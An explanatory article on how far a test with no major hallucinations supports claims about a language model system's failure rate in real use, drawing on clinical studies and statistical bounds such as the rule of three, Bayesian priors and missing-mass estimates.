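# Rare hallucinations in language model systems: what a test with no major hallucinations shows about real use

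## What a test with no major hallucinations reports

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A language model system is such a model together with the instructions, documents and software around it. These systems sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the material a user supplied. Before a hospital or law firm starts using a system, somebody usually runs it on a set of sample inputs and asks experts to check the outputs. If the experts find no serious hallucinations, the result is encouraging, but it covers only the sample. The same system can still produce a serious hallucination once people use it.

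A 2026 study at a Boston clinic reported a zero of this kind. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. One hundred adults completed a text chat with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched on a shared screen. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) lists the four criteria for stopping a chat: immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, significant distress over the interaction, potential for clinical harm, and a request from the patient to end it. The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats. Two of the Google researchers presented this result as evidence of AMIE's conversational safety in *Exploring the feasibility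 of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026).

Strictly, zero safety stops means only that no chat was interrupted for safety reasons, not that there were no hallucinations. The investigators planned for both. After each chat, the supervising physician talked with the patient, under instructions to correct any errors or hallucinations that had come up. In the one such case, AMIE's text described a patient's past operation as upcoming, and the supervisor corrected the date. Brodeur and colleagues mention two other remarks by supervisors, one to rule out an emergency and one to explain when to seek emergency care.

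The counts in the peer-reviewed version are a little different. Schaekermann (2026) announced that version on October 8 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* gives its counts as one hallucination and five clinical clarifications among the 98 patients who also kept their appointment. In both versions, the same set of conversations yielded no safety stops and at least one hallucination.

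It is debatable whether the wrong date was a serious error. A doctor who thought the operation had not happened yet would have no reason to look for complications from it, but the patient knew it had and could correct the doctor. The physicians could count stops without deciding whether the error was serious.

### What counts as a hallucination, and as a major one

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines hallucination as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. For testing, it helps to distinguish content that is false from content that is not supported by the source the model should have relied on. Either counts as a hallucination, and one can occur without the other. Suppose a note records that a patient takes aspirin, but nobody mentioned aspirin in the consultation. If the patient does take it, the statement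 is true but still unsupported. A summary that faithfully repeats a patient's mistaken account of a dose is supported by its source but false, and a reviewer who only compares it with the transcript will miss the error.

A major hallucination is one that could change an important decision or cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The last clause matters, because it makes reviewers grade the error itself, with no credit for the alert doctor who might have caught it. (AMIE's wrong surgery date remains a hallucination even though a supervisor fixed it.)

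Some definitions of hallucination exclude harmless inventions. For example, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) defines a medical hallucination as output that is incorrect, inconsistent or unsupported "in ways that could alter clinical decisions". Finding no hallucinations under that definition means roughly that there were no major ones, which is a much weaker result than finding none under a definition that also covers harmless inventions. Testers therefore have to write down exactly what counts as a hallucination before the reviewers start.

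An output is whatever text the evaluators grade as one piece, such as a note, an answer, or a whole conversation. The test set is the collection of inputs they run the system on. Deployment is the use of the system by real users on real inputs, after testing. The failure rate is the share of outputs that contain a major hallucination, over a stated population of inputs. A test is clean if the reviewers observed no major hallucinations. A clean test therefore gives a count from the test set, but a hospital wants to know the failure rate in deployment.

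### What the rate is a rate of

A study of clinical notes shows how much depends on these choices. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, varying the prompt or workflow between experiments. Eighteen experiments of 25 notes each gave 450 notes and 12,999 sentences. The team recruited 50 doctors to review the notes, two per note. They checked each sentence against the transcript and labelled it a hallucination if they found no evidence for it there. They marked a hallucination as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. A senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

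The reviewers found 191 hallucinated sentences (1.47%), 84 of them major. In one major case, the follow-up line included an urgent referral to the emergency department that was not in the transcript. A treatment plan of rest and Advil for pain was also not in its transcript, but counted as minor. The rule leaves room for judgement. Reviewers marked an invented link between chest pain and stress as major and one between a cough and smoking as minor, presumably because a doctor who attributes chest pain to stress may stop looking for a heart problem. One reviewer noted that the smoking remark was accurate, but it still counted as a hallucination because nobody had said it in the consultation.

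The 1.47% is a rate per sentence. A doctor who signs notes cares about the rate per note, which is higher because a note has many sentences and one bad sentence spoils it. The 84 sentences with major hallucinations could have spoiled as many as 84 of the 450 notes, nearly one in five, or far fewer if they clustered in a few notes. A buyer who takes "under 2%" to mean two bad notes in a hundred has mistaken the rate per sentence for the rate per note. Similarly, a chat system's error rate per reply will be much lower than its rate per conversation.

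The pooled figure also doesn't describe any system that someone could have used, because Asgari and colleagues combined results from good and bad prompts. One abandoned workflow produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations in its 25 notes. The total also includes an experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves. They hallucinated slightly more than the model and left out less. For a decision about a particular system, only the experiments on that exact configuration are relevant, and each of those had 25 notes.

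Omissions are relevant facts from the consultation that the note leaves out. In one series of experiments, the team cut major omissions from 61 to 0 over 25 notes by rewriting the instructions for one structured type of note. Hallucinations of all kinds fell only from 4 to 3, and 2 of the remaining 3 were major. A team that had looked only for major omissions could have published a perfect score for this configuration. The other leading configuration, with a differently built prompt, had 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, so neither of the two best configurations was free of major hallucinations.

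The team used a version of GPT-4 that developers have long since replaced, so 1.47% should not be taken as the rate of a current system. All the authors worked at the time for Tortus AI, and the prompts were for its product. The procedure is still useful. It uses a written severity rule, two reviewers, a third to settle disputes, and counts that readers can trace back to sentences.

*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found that only two had counted hallucinations. One of the two, *Assessing the Quality of ChatGPT Responses to Dementia Caregivers' Questions* (Aguirre, Hilsabeck and colleagues, 2024), took 60 questions that people caring for someone with dementia had posted on Reddit and put them to ChatGPT-3.5. Three clinicians scored each answer on five qualities and judged none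 of the answers fabricated or harmful.

Four of the 60 answers still failed to earn the point for factuality, which required only that an answer contain no inaccurate or false information. By the definition above, those four contained hallucinations, though probably minor ones, since the clinicians thought none of the answers harmful. It was therefore fair to report "no fabricated answers", but "no hallucinations" would have been false.

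Other answers were borderline. In one, ChatGPT suggested a short hospital stay for a person who, according to the post, was already in hospital. Aguirre and colleagues treated this as a failure of interpretation, but another team might have called it a conflict with the source and counted it as a hallucination.

### From "none observed" to "none in use"

Even if a test counts the right event, uses a clear rule and finds no major hallucinations, the system may still produce them in use. The test may have had too few cases, its cases may not have represented real ones, the reviewers may have missed errors, or something may have changed after the test.

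The easiest limitation to see is sample size. Twenty-five notes, 60 answers and 100 conversations are small samples compared with the traffic of a working system; the Boston clinic alone scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits while the AMIE study ran. A failure that occurs once in several hundred outputs will usually not appear in a test of that size, so a test can find no failures even when the true rate is well above zero. Asgari and colleagues used a likelihood scale whose lowest band, "very low", covers errors that occur in under 1% of cases, which they translate as half an example in 25. A test of 25 notes will usually not distinguish an error in that band from one that never happens.

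Testing more cases does not help much if they differ from the cases in real use. The AMIE investigators admitted only patients whose records listed English as their primary language, who had a single main complaint and who could use a device other than a phone. They excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere. These limits were reasonable for a first study with real patients. Two patients still passed the screening and began chats about excluded subjects, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, because their charts listed a different reason for the visit. The investigators could remove those two from the study, but a clinic that deploys the system will have to serve such patients.

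The dementia questions had a similar slant. Aguirre and colleagues dropped posts in which the writer was only venting or the diagnosis was unclear. Just one of the 60 writers was caring for a spouse, compared with about 60% of dementia caregivers nationally. They also did not test whether ChatGPT would answer the same post differently if asked again.

Reviewers can also miss errors. Having two doctors review the output, with a senior colleague to step in when they disagree, is careful, but a hallucination that both doctors overlook is still counted as a correct sentence. AMIE's supervisors had a harder job, since each watched a live conversation alone and had to spot false details as they went by. The patients' own doctors received a transcript and might have served as a second check, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, the doctor had not had a chance to read the transcript or its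 summary before the visit. A team can measure how often its reviewers miss major hallucinations. Until it does, it cannot tell how far a result of "none observed" is due to missed errors.

Finally, people may be using a different system from the one that passed the test. During the AMIE study, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 encounters because the chats had become slow. Brodeur and colleagues expected only a minimal loss of performance, and they may well have been right. Still, the 100 conversations without a safety stop are closer to 50 conversations with one system and 50 with another.

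Changing the workflow can increase major hallucinations even when the model stays the same. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues kept GPT-4 but had it extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list, which seemed likely to make the notes more accurate. Major hallucinations over 25 notes rose to 25, compared with 4 in an earlier configuration that wrote the note directly. The team caught the problem because it tested the new workflow before any clinic used it.

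## How high the failure rate can be after a clean test

A clean test rules out high failure rates but not low ones, and a short calculation shows how high the rate could still be. The calculation accounts for sample size but not the other limitations described above, and it assumes the test cases are independent random draws from real use, so its result is usually a best case.

### The zero-failure bound

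Let p be the failure rate. A single output is then free of major hallucinations with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the probability that all n outputs in a test are free of them is

(1 − p)^n

If a system fails in 1% of outputs, the probability that a test of 100 outputs finds no failures is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would start to be surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a probability of 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

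p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any system with a higher failure rate than this would pass the test less than 5% of the time. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, identifies the formula as the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the probabilities above directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve.

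The equation can be solved approximately without a calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommended that surgeons keep the rule in mind whenever they read of a complication rate of zero in a sample of more than 30.

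| Outputs in a clean test | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Chance that a system failing once in 1,000 outputs passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 98% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 94% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 90% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

The three smallest sizes are those of the 25-note experiments, the 60 dementia answers and the 100 AMIE chats described earlier.

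The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If many teams tested many systems and each calculated its exact upper bound, whatever the test result, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or above the true failure rate of the system tested. A claim that this particular system's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below its bound would also require an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.

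A clean test of 100 outputs would not be very surprising if the system failed 3% of the time, 1% of the time, one time in a million or never. The 3% bound is therefore not an estimate of how often the system fails.

### From 1,000 test outputs to 100,000 in use

Suppose a hospital tests a system on 1,000 outputs, finds no major hallucinations, and then uses it to produce 100,000 outputs a month. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.299%, so the test result is compatible with up to about 300 failures a month, or ten a day.

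The system may well be much better than that. If its true rate is 1 in 1,000, it had a 37% chance of passing and will produce about 100 failures a month. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, it had a 90% chance of passing and will produce about 10. A perfect system would pass every time, so passing this test does little to distinguish a perfect system from one that produces ten major hallucinations a month. These failures can follow even a well-run test because the hospital looks at 100 times as many outputs each month as it did before release.

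An experiment with known failure rates shows the same thing. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small language models call a software tool repeatedly and made the tool fail at random, at rates from 1 in 5 down to 1 in 10,000. No failures occurred in the 90 runs at the three lowest rates, which were 1 in 1,000 and below. Someone who saw only those results might have concluded that the tool never failed. To study how the models reacted at those rates, Mao had to build a second setup that guaranteed a failure.

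Treating the observed zero as the true rate in later calculations is risky. *The First Positive* gives an example from medical screening for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test has produced no false positives in 13,000 people, an analyst who takes the false-positive rate to be zero will conclude that every positive result is genuine. If the rate is really 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are genuine, and a test of 13,000 people could easily produce no false positives at that rate. A hospital makes the same mistake if it multiplies an observed failure rate of zero by 100,000 outputs and plans for no failures.

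### Wilson and Bayesian versions

Different software will give the hospital different upper limits on the failure rate for the same 1,000 clean outputs. The most familiar margin-of-error formula fails here because it calculates the margin from the observed rate, so an observed rate of zero gives a margin of zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that common approximate methods cannot be applied when no adverse event has occurred. The methods below can be used when no failures have been observed.

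| Method | Upper limit after 1,000 clean outputs | Failures per 100,000 outputs at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 0.299% | 299 |
| Wilson, upper end of a two-sided 95% interval | 0.383% | 383 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, 95% | 0.299% | 299 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior, 95% | 0.192% | 192 |

The Wilson interval is an approximation that still works when a test finds no failures. Its upper end is then z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. Most of the gap between the Wilson limit of 0.383% and the exact one-sided limit of 0.299% arises because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end. The exact method with the same 2.5% gives 0.368%. Some programs offer a one-sided Wilson bound, with z at 1.645, which gives 0.27% for this test. That is slightly too low, since a system with that failure rate would pass 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% intended for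 a 95% bound.

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and update it with the results. The usual choice here is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After n clean outputs, a stays the same and b becomes b + n. The average of the updated distribution is a/(a + b + n), which is above zero however large n is. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) gives equal weight to every rate from 0 to 100%, while the Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½) puts more weight near 0 and 100%.

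Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but the average failure rate is 0.1% under the uniform prior and 0.05% under the Jeffreys prior, so the hospital should expect 100 failures a month under the first and 50 under the second. The choice of prior matters this much because the test found no failures. If it had found ten, the two averages would have differed by only about 5%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes from such conflicts that analysts should use a prior that represents what they know and consider the whole range of uncertainty. It also warns that a cautious upper bound can distort later calculations. For example, a hospital that compares two systems by their upper bounds may reject the better one because its developer tested it on fewer cases.

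An informative prior can also determine the upper limit almost entirely. A prior with a = 1 and b = 10,000 is roughly equivalent to having already seen 10,000 clean outputs. Its 95% upper limit is 0.030% before the test and 0.027% after another 1,000 clean outputs, so the test adds almost nothing. With a = 1 and b = 100, the same test lowers the limit from 3.0% to 0.27%. The limit is therefore worth calculating both before and after the test. If the two are close, the claim depends on the prior, and whoever makes the claim has to justify the prior. Good results from an earlier version might partly justify it, but only if the new version behaves similarly.

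### How the bound goes wrong

All of these formulas depend on a correct n, which is easy to get wrong. In *R-BED*, a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, evaluators fix the unit of exposure, such as a request or a session, before they state a failure probability (Srivastava, 2026). The unit has to be the same in the test and in the deployment forecast. It also matters which units could have failed.

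Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) corrected an error of this kind in *Bounded Loops* after an outside reviewer found it. They studied gates, which are programs that check whether an AI agent has properly completed a task. To measure how often the gates accepted bad work, they made 271 altered copies of finished work, 209 with real damage and 62 with harmless changes. The gates accepted none of the damaged copies. An earlier version of the paper used all 271 copies to calculate an upper bound of 1.4% on the rate at which gates accept damaged work. But only the 209 damaged copies could be wrongly accepted, and using that number raises the bound to 1.8%.

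The same team had earlier left 84 of 233 trials out of the denominator without noticing. In those trials, the gate had reported that it could not run. The failure rate looked perfect because the difficult cases were missing. A hallucination test has the same weakness if the analyst discards outputs that reviewers marked as impossible to verify. The analyst must also decide whether to count refusals. If the system declined to answer 300 of the hospital's 1,000 questions, the bound per answer is 0.43%, based on 700 answers. The bound per question asked is still 0.3%, provided that the system refuses as often in deployment.

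Related cases are a more common problem. Suppose that the hospital's 1,000 outputs were answers to five questions about each of 200 documents. A document with a confusing layout may cause trouble in all five answers, so five answers about one document tell the hospital less than five answers about different documents. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if failures on the same document are unrelated and 1 if the answers always fail or succeed together. With m questions per document and correlation r, the effective sample size is approximately

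n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With five questions and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 outputs count as about 333 independent cases (1,000/3). The upper bound rises from 0.3% to 0.9%, or from about 300 failures a month to about 900.

The hospital cannot estimate the correlation from a clean test, because there are no failures to correlate. It has to use a value from an earlier test that found failures, or assume one. It can also avoid needing the correlation by counting documents instead of outputs. Two hundred documents without a failure give an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of documents that cause any failure. The share of outputs that fail cannot be higher than that, so the 1.5% bound holds for outputs too, whatever the correlation, as long as the hospital drew the documents independently.

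In simulations of an agent's workflow, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated ordinary 95% intervals for the rate across all steps. The intervals contained the true rate only 61% of the time when all the data came from a single step, compared with 98% when the data came from 30 steps. A hospital would do better to ask one question about each of 1,000 documents than to ask many questions about a few.

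The formula still holds if a team stops a test early during a clean run, with n set to the number of outputs reviewed, but not if the team restarts or extends the test after a failure. Suppose a team wants to show a rate below 1% and therefore needs 299 clean outputs. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt. If the team starts again after each failure, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40%. With enough attempts, any system that doesn't fail every time will eventually pass. If the team reports only the successful attempt, readers can't tell that the bound is invalid.

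A team that wants to look at results as they come in can use a confidence sequence, which Chang recommends when the decision to stop testing depends on the data. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain the true rate. The team can check after every output and stop at any point, but the interval is wider than it would be if the sample size were fixed in advance. On one of their datasets, Bhardwaj and colleagues got an upper bound of 6.6% with a fixed-sample method and 19.2% with one that allows continuous checking.

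A clean result is most misleading when the test set is reused after fixing the failures it revealed. Bhardwaj and colleagues used their damaged copies to find faulty gates, repaired the gates, and ran the largest set of copies again. The gates wrongly accepted none of the 171 copies, which put an upper bound of 2.2% on the false acceptance rate. They then froze the gates and tried a new kind of damage that kept a document's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 of these copies, or 23.3%.

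The new copies differed in kind from the old ones, so the jump in failures doesn't measure the effect of reuse alone. It does show that zero failures on the old copies was weak evidence about the failure rate on new ones. The team had already fixed the problems in the old copies, so those copies were no longer a random sample. The same is true of the cases in a hallucination test when a developer rewrites a prompt until the test comes out clean. The old cases are still useful for checking that a repaired fault hasn't returned, but an upper bound on the failure rate requires new cases.

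### When there are many types of failure

Major hallucinations come in different types, such as an invented dose or a referral that nobody made. After a clean test, the ordinary upper bound on the failure rate applies to all types combined. If at most 0.3% of outputs contain a major hallucination of any type, no single type can occur more often than that.

The rule of three can be unreliable when it is applied to a type of hallucination chosen because it did not appear in the test. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 outputs contained a few wrong dates but no invented doses, and someone applies the rule to invented doses alone. If there are 100 types, each with a true rate just above 0.3%, about five will fail to appear by chance. Applying the rule to those five afterwards would give each an upper bound of 0.3%, which is below its true rate.

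Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study the highest rate among the types that a sample has missed. If there are M possible types and the tester lists them in advance, a simple 95% upper bound on that rate is

ln(M / 0.05) / n

With one type, the bound is the rule of three. With 1,000 outputs, it is 0.76% for 100 types and 0.99% for 1,000 types. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of types, so even a long list raises it only modestly. The tester has to count every type on the list, though, because Colombi and colleagues show that correcting only for the types that did not appear in the test invalidates the guarantee. They also derive tighter bounds that use how often the other types appeared.

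Nobody can list every type of hallucination in advance. Colombi and colleagues prove that when the number of types has no limit, the sample size alone cannot give a useful bound. A bound is still possible if it uses the observed counts and the rates of all the types add up to a finite total. A hospital can more simply keep a category for "any other major hallucination" and report the combined rate alongside the separate ones.

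### Planning the size of a test

Run in reverse, the formula gives the number of clean outputs needed to show that the failure rate is below a target t:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − t), rounded up

A target of 1% takes 299 clean outputs, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every output, the second of these tests takes about 1,000 hours of their time and the third about 10,000. (The ten minutes is only an illustration, but a clinician checking a long note against a transcript could easily need that.)

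The hospital can also plan the size of the test from the number of failures it will accept in use. If it accepts an average of k failures in every V outputs, its target rate is k/V and it needs about 3V/k test outputs with no failures. To show that 100,000 outputs a month will contain fewer than one failure on average, it would have to review about 300,000 outputs before release, equal to three months of production, and find no failures.

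Tests of these sizes are large enough to make a bad system fail, but a good system can fail them too. A system whose true failure rate is half the target passes only 22% of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of the target passes only 74% of the time. A developer who expects to meet a 0.1% target comfortably may still see a failure in 2,995 outputs, and will then be tempted to restart the test.

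A larger test that allows one failure can help, but the team has to choose this rule before the test begins. Showing a rate below 0.1% with at most one failure takes about 4,740 outputs, instead of 2,995 when no failures are allowed. A system with a true failure rate one-tenth of the target then passes about 92% of the time. If the team planned for zero failures in 1,000 outputs and found one, it should report an upper bound of about 0.47%.

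The calculation also assumes perfect reviewers; if they miss some failures, the test has to be larger still.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Engineers debated this question about aircraft software long before language models. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what evidence could show that a program met this requirement. They found that an observer with no prior beliefs who sees a program run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run that long again without failure. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation to give even odds of another billion.

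The same reasoning applies to the hospital's test. With a uniform prior, 1,000 clean outputs imply about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean, and about a 1% chance that all 100,000 outputs in the first month will be clean.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They made the same argument in a 1993 journal article, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

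Finding and fixing faults one at a time does not solve the problem, because the frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. Each further gain in reliability required proportionally more testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program and estimated that finding the last fault that needed removing would take about 22 billion test cases.

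Besides test results, engineers know how a system was designed, how similar systems have performed and what they can prove about it. In Bayesian terms, this evidence belongs in the prior, and a strong enough prior can support a strong claim after a small test.

Littlewood and Strigini accept the logic but doubt that the evidence is usually strong enough. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of clean testing that a program has even odds of running for a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the program a 46% chance of doing so before any testing, so the observer has to believe almost the whole claim at the start. A good track record alone does not justify enough confidence. If a developer's last nine products all met a requirement, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the tenth will is 10/11, or about 91%, which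 is encouraging but far from the certainty that the claim needs.

Proving part of a system safe can reduce the testing it needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines random testing with automated reasoning about a program's code. In its introductory example, the reasoning shows that the program is safe on the 99.43% of inputs that take one branch, so only the remaining 0.57% need to be sampled. On programs whose rare failures are concentrated in particular regions, the combination needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. A language model has no comparable set of branches to prove safe one by one, but the ordinary software around it does. For instance, a developer might be able to prove that a filter blocks every dose that does not appear in the patient's record, which would rule out one type of failure without sampling.

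In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier argument but objected that other writers often misread it as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, below which no claim was possible. The failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect.

Language model systems often have far less extreme targets than one failure in a billion hours. A well-funded test can show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 is expensive but possible. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million clean outputs, and at that level the argument from aircraft software fully applies.

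Littlewood and Strigini also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, which shifted doubt to other parts of testing, including the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each result is correct. This shift is even greater for language models, because a developer can generate three million outputs fairly cheaply, but a person or program then has to recognise any major hallucination among them.

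## Checking the test cases and the reviewers

The hospital's upper bound of 0.3% holds only for inputs like those in its test and for errors that its reviewers would catch. The hospital can check both conditions.

### Where the cases come from

Ideally, the test cases are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. The hospital might draw 1,000 consultations at random from last month's records. In practice, testers often use whatever cases are easy to get, so anyone judging the result should ask who chose the cases and how. It also helps to compare the cases with real traffic by type of user, language, kind of document and length. A system that summarises two-page letters well may invent details when a patient's file runs to 200 pages.

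Published tests are often narrow. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies. Only two used data from institutions or patient groups that were not involved in development. Half used data from intensive care units, and 87% used only English text. If a test on English text from intensive care units finds no major hallucinations, that is weak evidence about how the system would perform in a Spanish-speaking outpatient clinic.

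A test gives no upper bound on the failure rate for inputs it left out. Suppose the hospital excluded scanned documents, which make up 5% of its traffic, from the test. The 0.3% bound then covers only the other 95%. The system could fail on every scanned document without the test detecting it, so the rate across all traffic could be as high as 5.3% (0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100%). Nobody expects a rate that high, but the hospital should either test some scanned documents or stop the system from accepting them.

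Testers can also make cases easier by tidying them. For *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), a physician in Ghent rewrote 30 real discharge letters to hide the patients' identities. The rewriting may have removed the half-finished phrases and ambiguous references found in ordinary letters. The paper therefore treats its accuracy figures as an upper limit on what the system would achieve in practice.

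### Rare groups of patients

Even a random sample can miss a serious problem that affects few people. Suppose 1% of the system's outputs at the hospital concern dialysis patients, and 2% of those outputs contain a major hallucination, while no others do. The overall failure rate is 0.02%, or 20 in 100,000 outputs. A random test of 1,000 outputs will include about 10 that concern dialysis patients, and there is an 82% chance that it will find no major hallucinations (0.9998^1000).

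The 0.3% bound is still correct, since 0.02% is well below it, but it applies to the average over all patients. For dialysis patients alone, ten clean outputs give an upper bound of 26%.

The hospital can find out more by deliberately testing extra dialysis cases. The table compares a purely random test with one of the same size that includes 300 dialysis cases.

| | 1,000 cases at random | 300 dialysis cases and 700 others |
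|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one failure | 18% | 99.8% |
| Upper bound for dialysis patients if clean | 26% | 1.0% |
| Upper bound for all traffic if clean | 0.30% | 0.42% |

The overall bound gets worse because only 700 cases now represent the other 99% of the traffic.

If the second test finds failures, the hospital has to reweight them. Suppose 6 of the 300 dialysis outputs fail and none of the other 700 do. The raw rate is 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%, which is 30 times too high because the test contains 30 times too many dialysis patients. Multiplying each group's failure rate by its share of real traffic and adding the results gives the correct rate: 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.02%.

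This method requires a reliable figure for each group's share of traffic, and the number of outputs needed grows with the number of groups. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of 20 groups, the hospital would need 299 clean outputs per group, or 5,980 in total. Somebody also has to suspect before the test begins that dialysis patients might be a problem.

### Kinds of input the test never reached

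Nobody can list every rare group in advance, but the hospital can estimate how much of its traffic belongs to kinds of input that never appeared in the test. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

share of traffic in untested kinds ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

Suppose the hospital sorts its 1,000 test cases by specialty, language and document type, and 120 of the resulting kinds contain exactly one case. Then an estimated 120/1,000, or about 12%, of real traffic belongs to kinds the test did not include.

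This works because each case can be treated as if it were the next to arrive and compared with the other 999. For 120 of the 1,000 cases, none of the others is of the same kind, so a case picked at random has a 12% chance of being new compared with the rest. The next case in real use should have about the same chance of being new.

For a hospital with 100,000 outputs a month, 12% is about 12,000 outputs on kinds of input that nobody has checked. The system may handle them well. If the test cases were a random sample, the 0.3% bound on the overall failure rate also limits the average failure rate on these inputs, but only to about 2.5% (0.3% divided by 0.12).

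The estimate is rough at this sample size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at most about 0.62/n for n cases, which means a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 cases. A margin guaranteed to hold 95% of the time is much wider. The formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts it at about 16 points for 1,000 cases and 5 points for 10,000. The hospital can use 10,000 past inputs because sorting them into kinds doesn't require anyone to grade outputs.

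The estimate also depends on how finely the hospital divides the kinds. It is 0% if the hospital counts every clinical note as the same kind and 100% if it treats every patient as a separate kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, showed this effect with sensor recordings of people's movements. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and then adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. As the kinds became finer, a larger share of the same data fell into kinds with few examples. When Pal and colleagues sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code, about 95% fell into kinds with fewer than five examples.

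A sensible division groups inputs on which the system is likely to behave similarly. The hospital should choose the groups before counting, because otherwise it could merge them until the estimate looked reassuring.

### Exam questions and simulated users

Before release, a developer may have no real inputs to sample. Many developers instead use exam questions or have a second language model play the user. Recent experiments show that both methods can give misleading results.

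The largest of these experiments on medical advice comes from Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to say what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some could consult one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

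The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full text of a scenario. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. One reason was that users left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely. Small differences in wording mattered too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

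Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the two substitutes for real users, predicted these problems. Bean and colleagues found that when a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, its users sometimes got the matching scenario right less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and they found different scenarios difficult than real people did.

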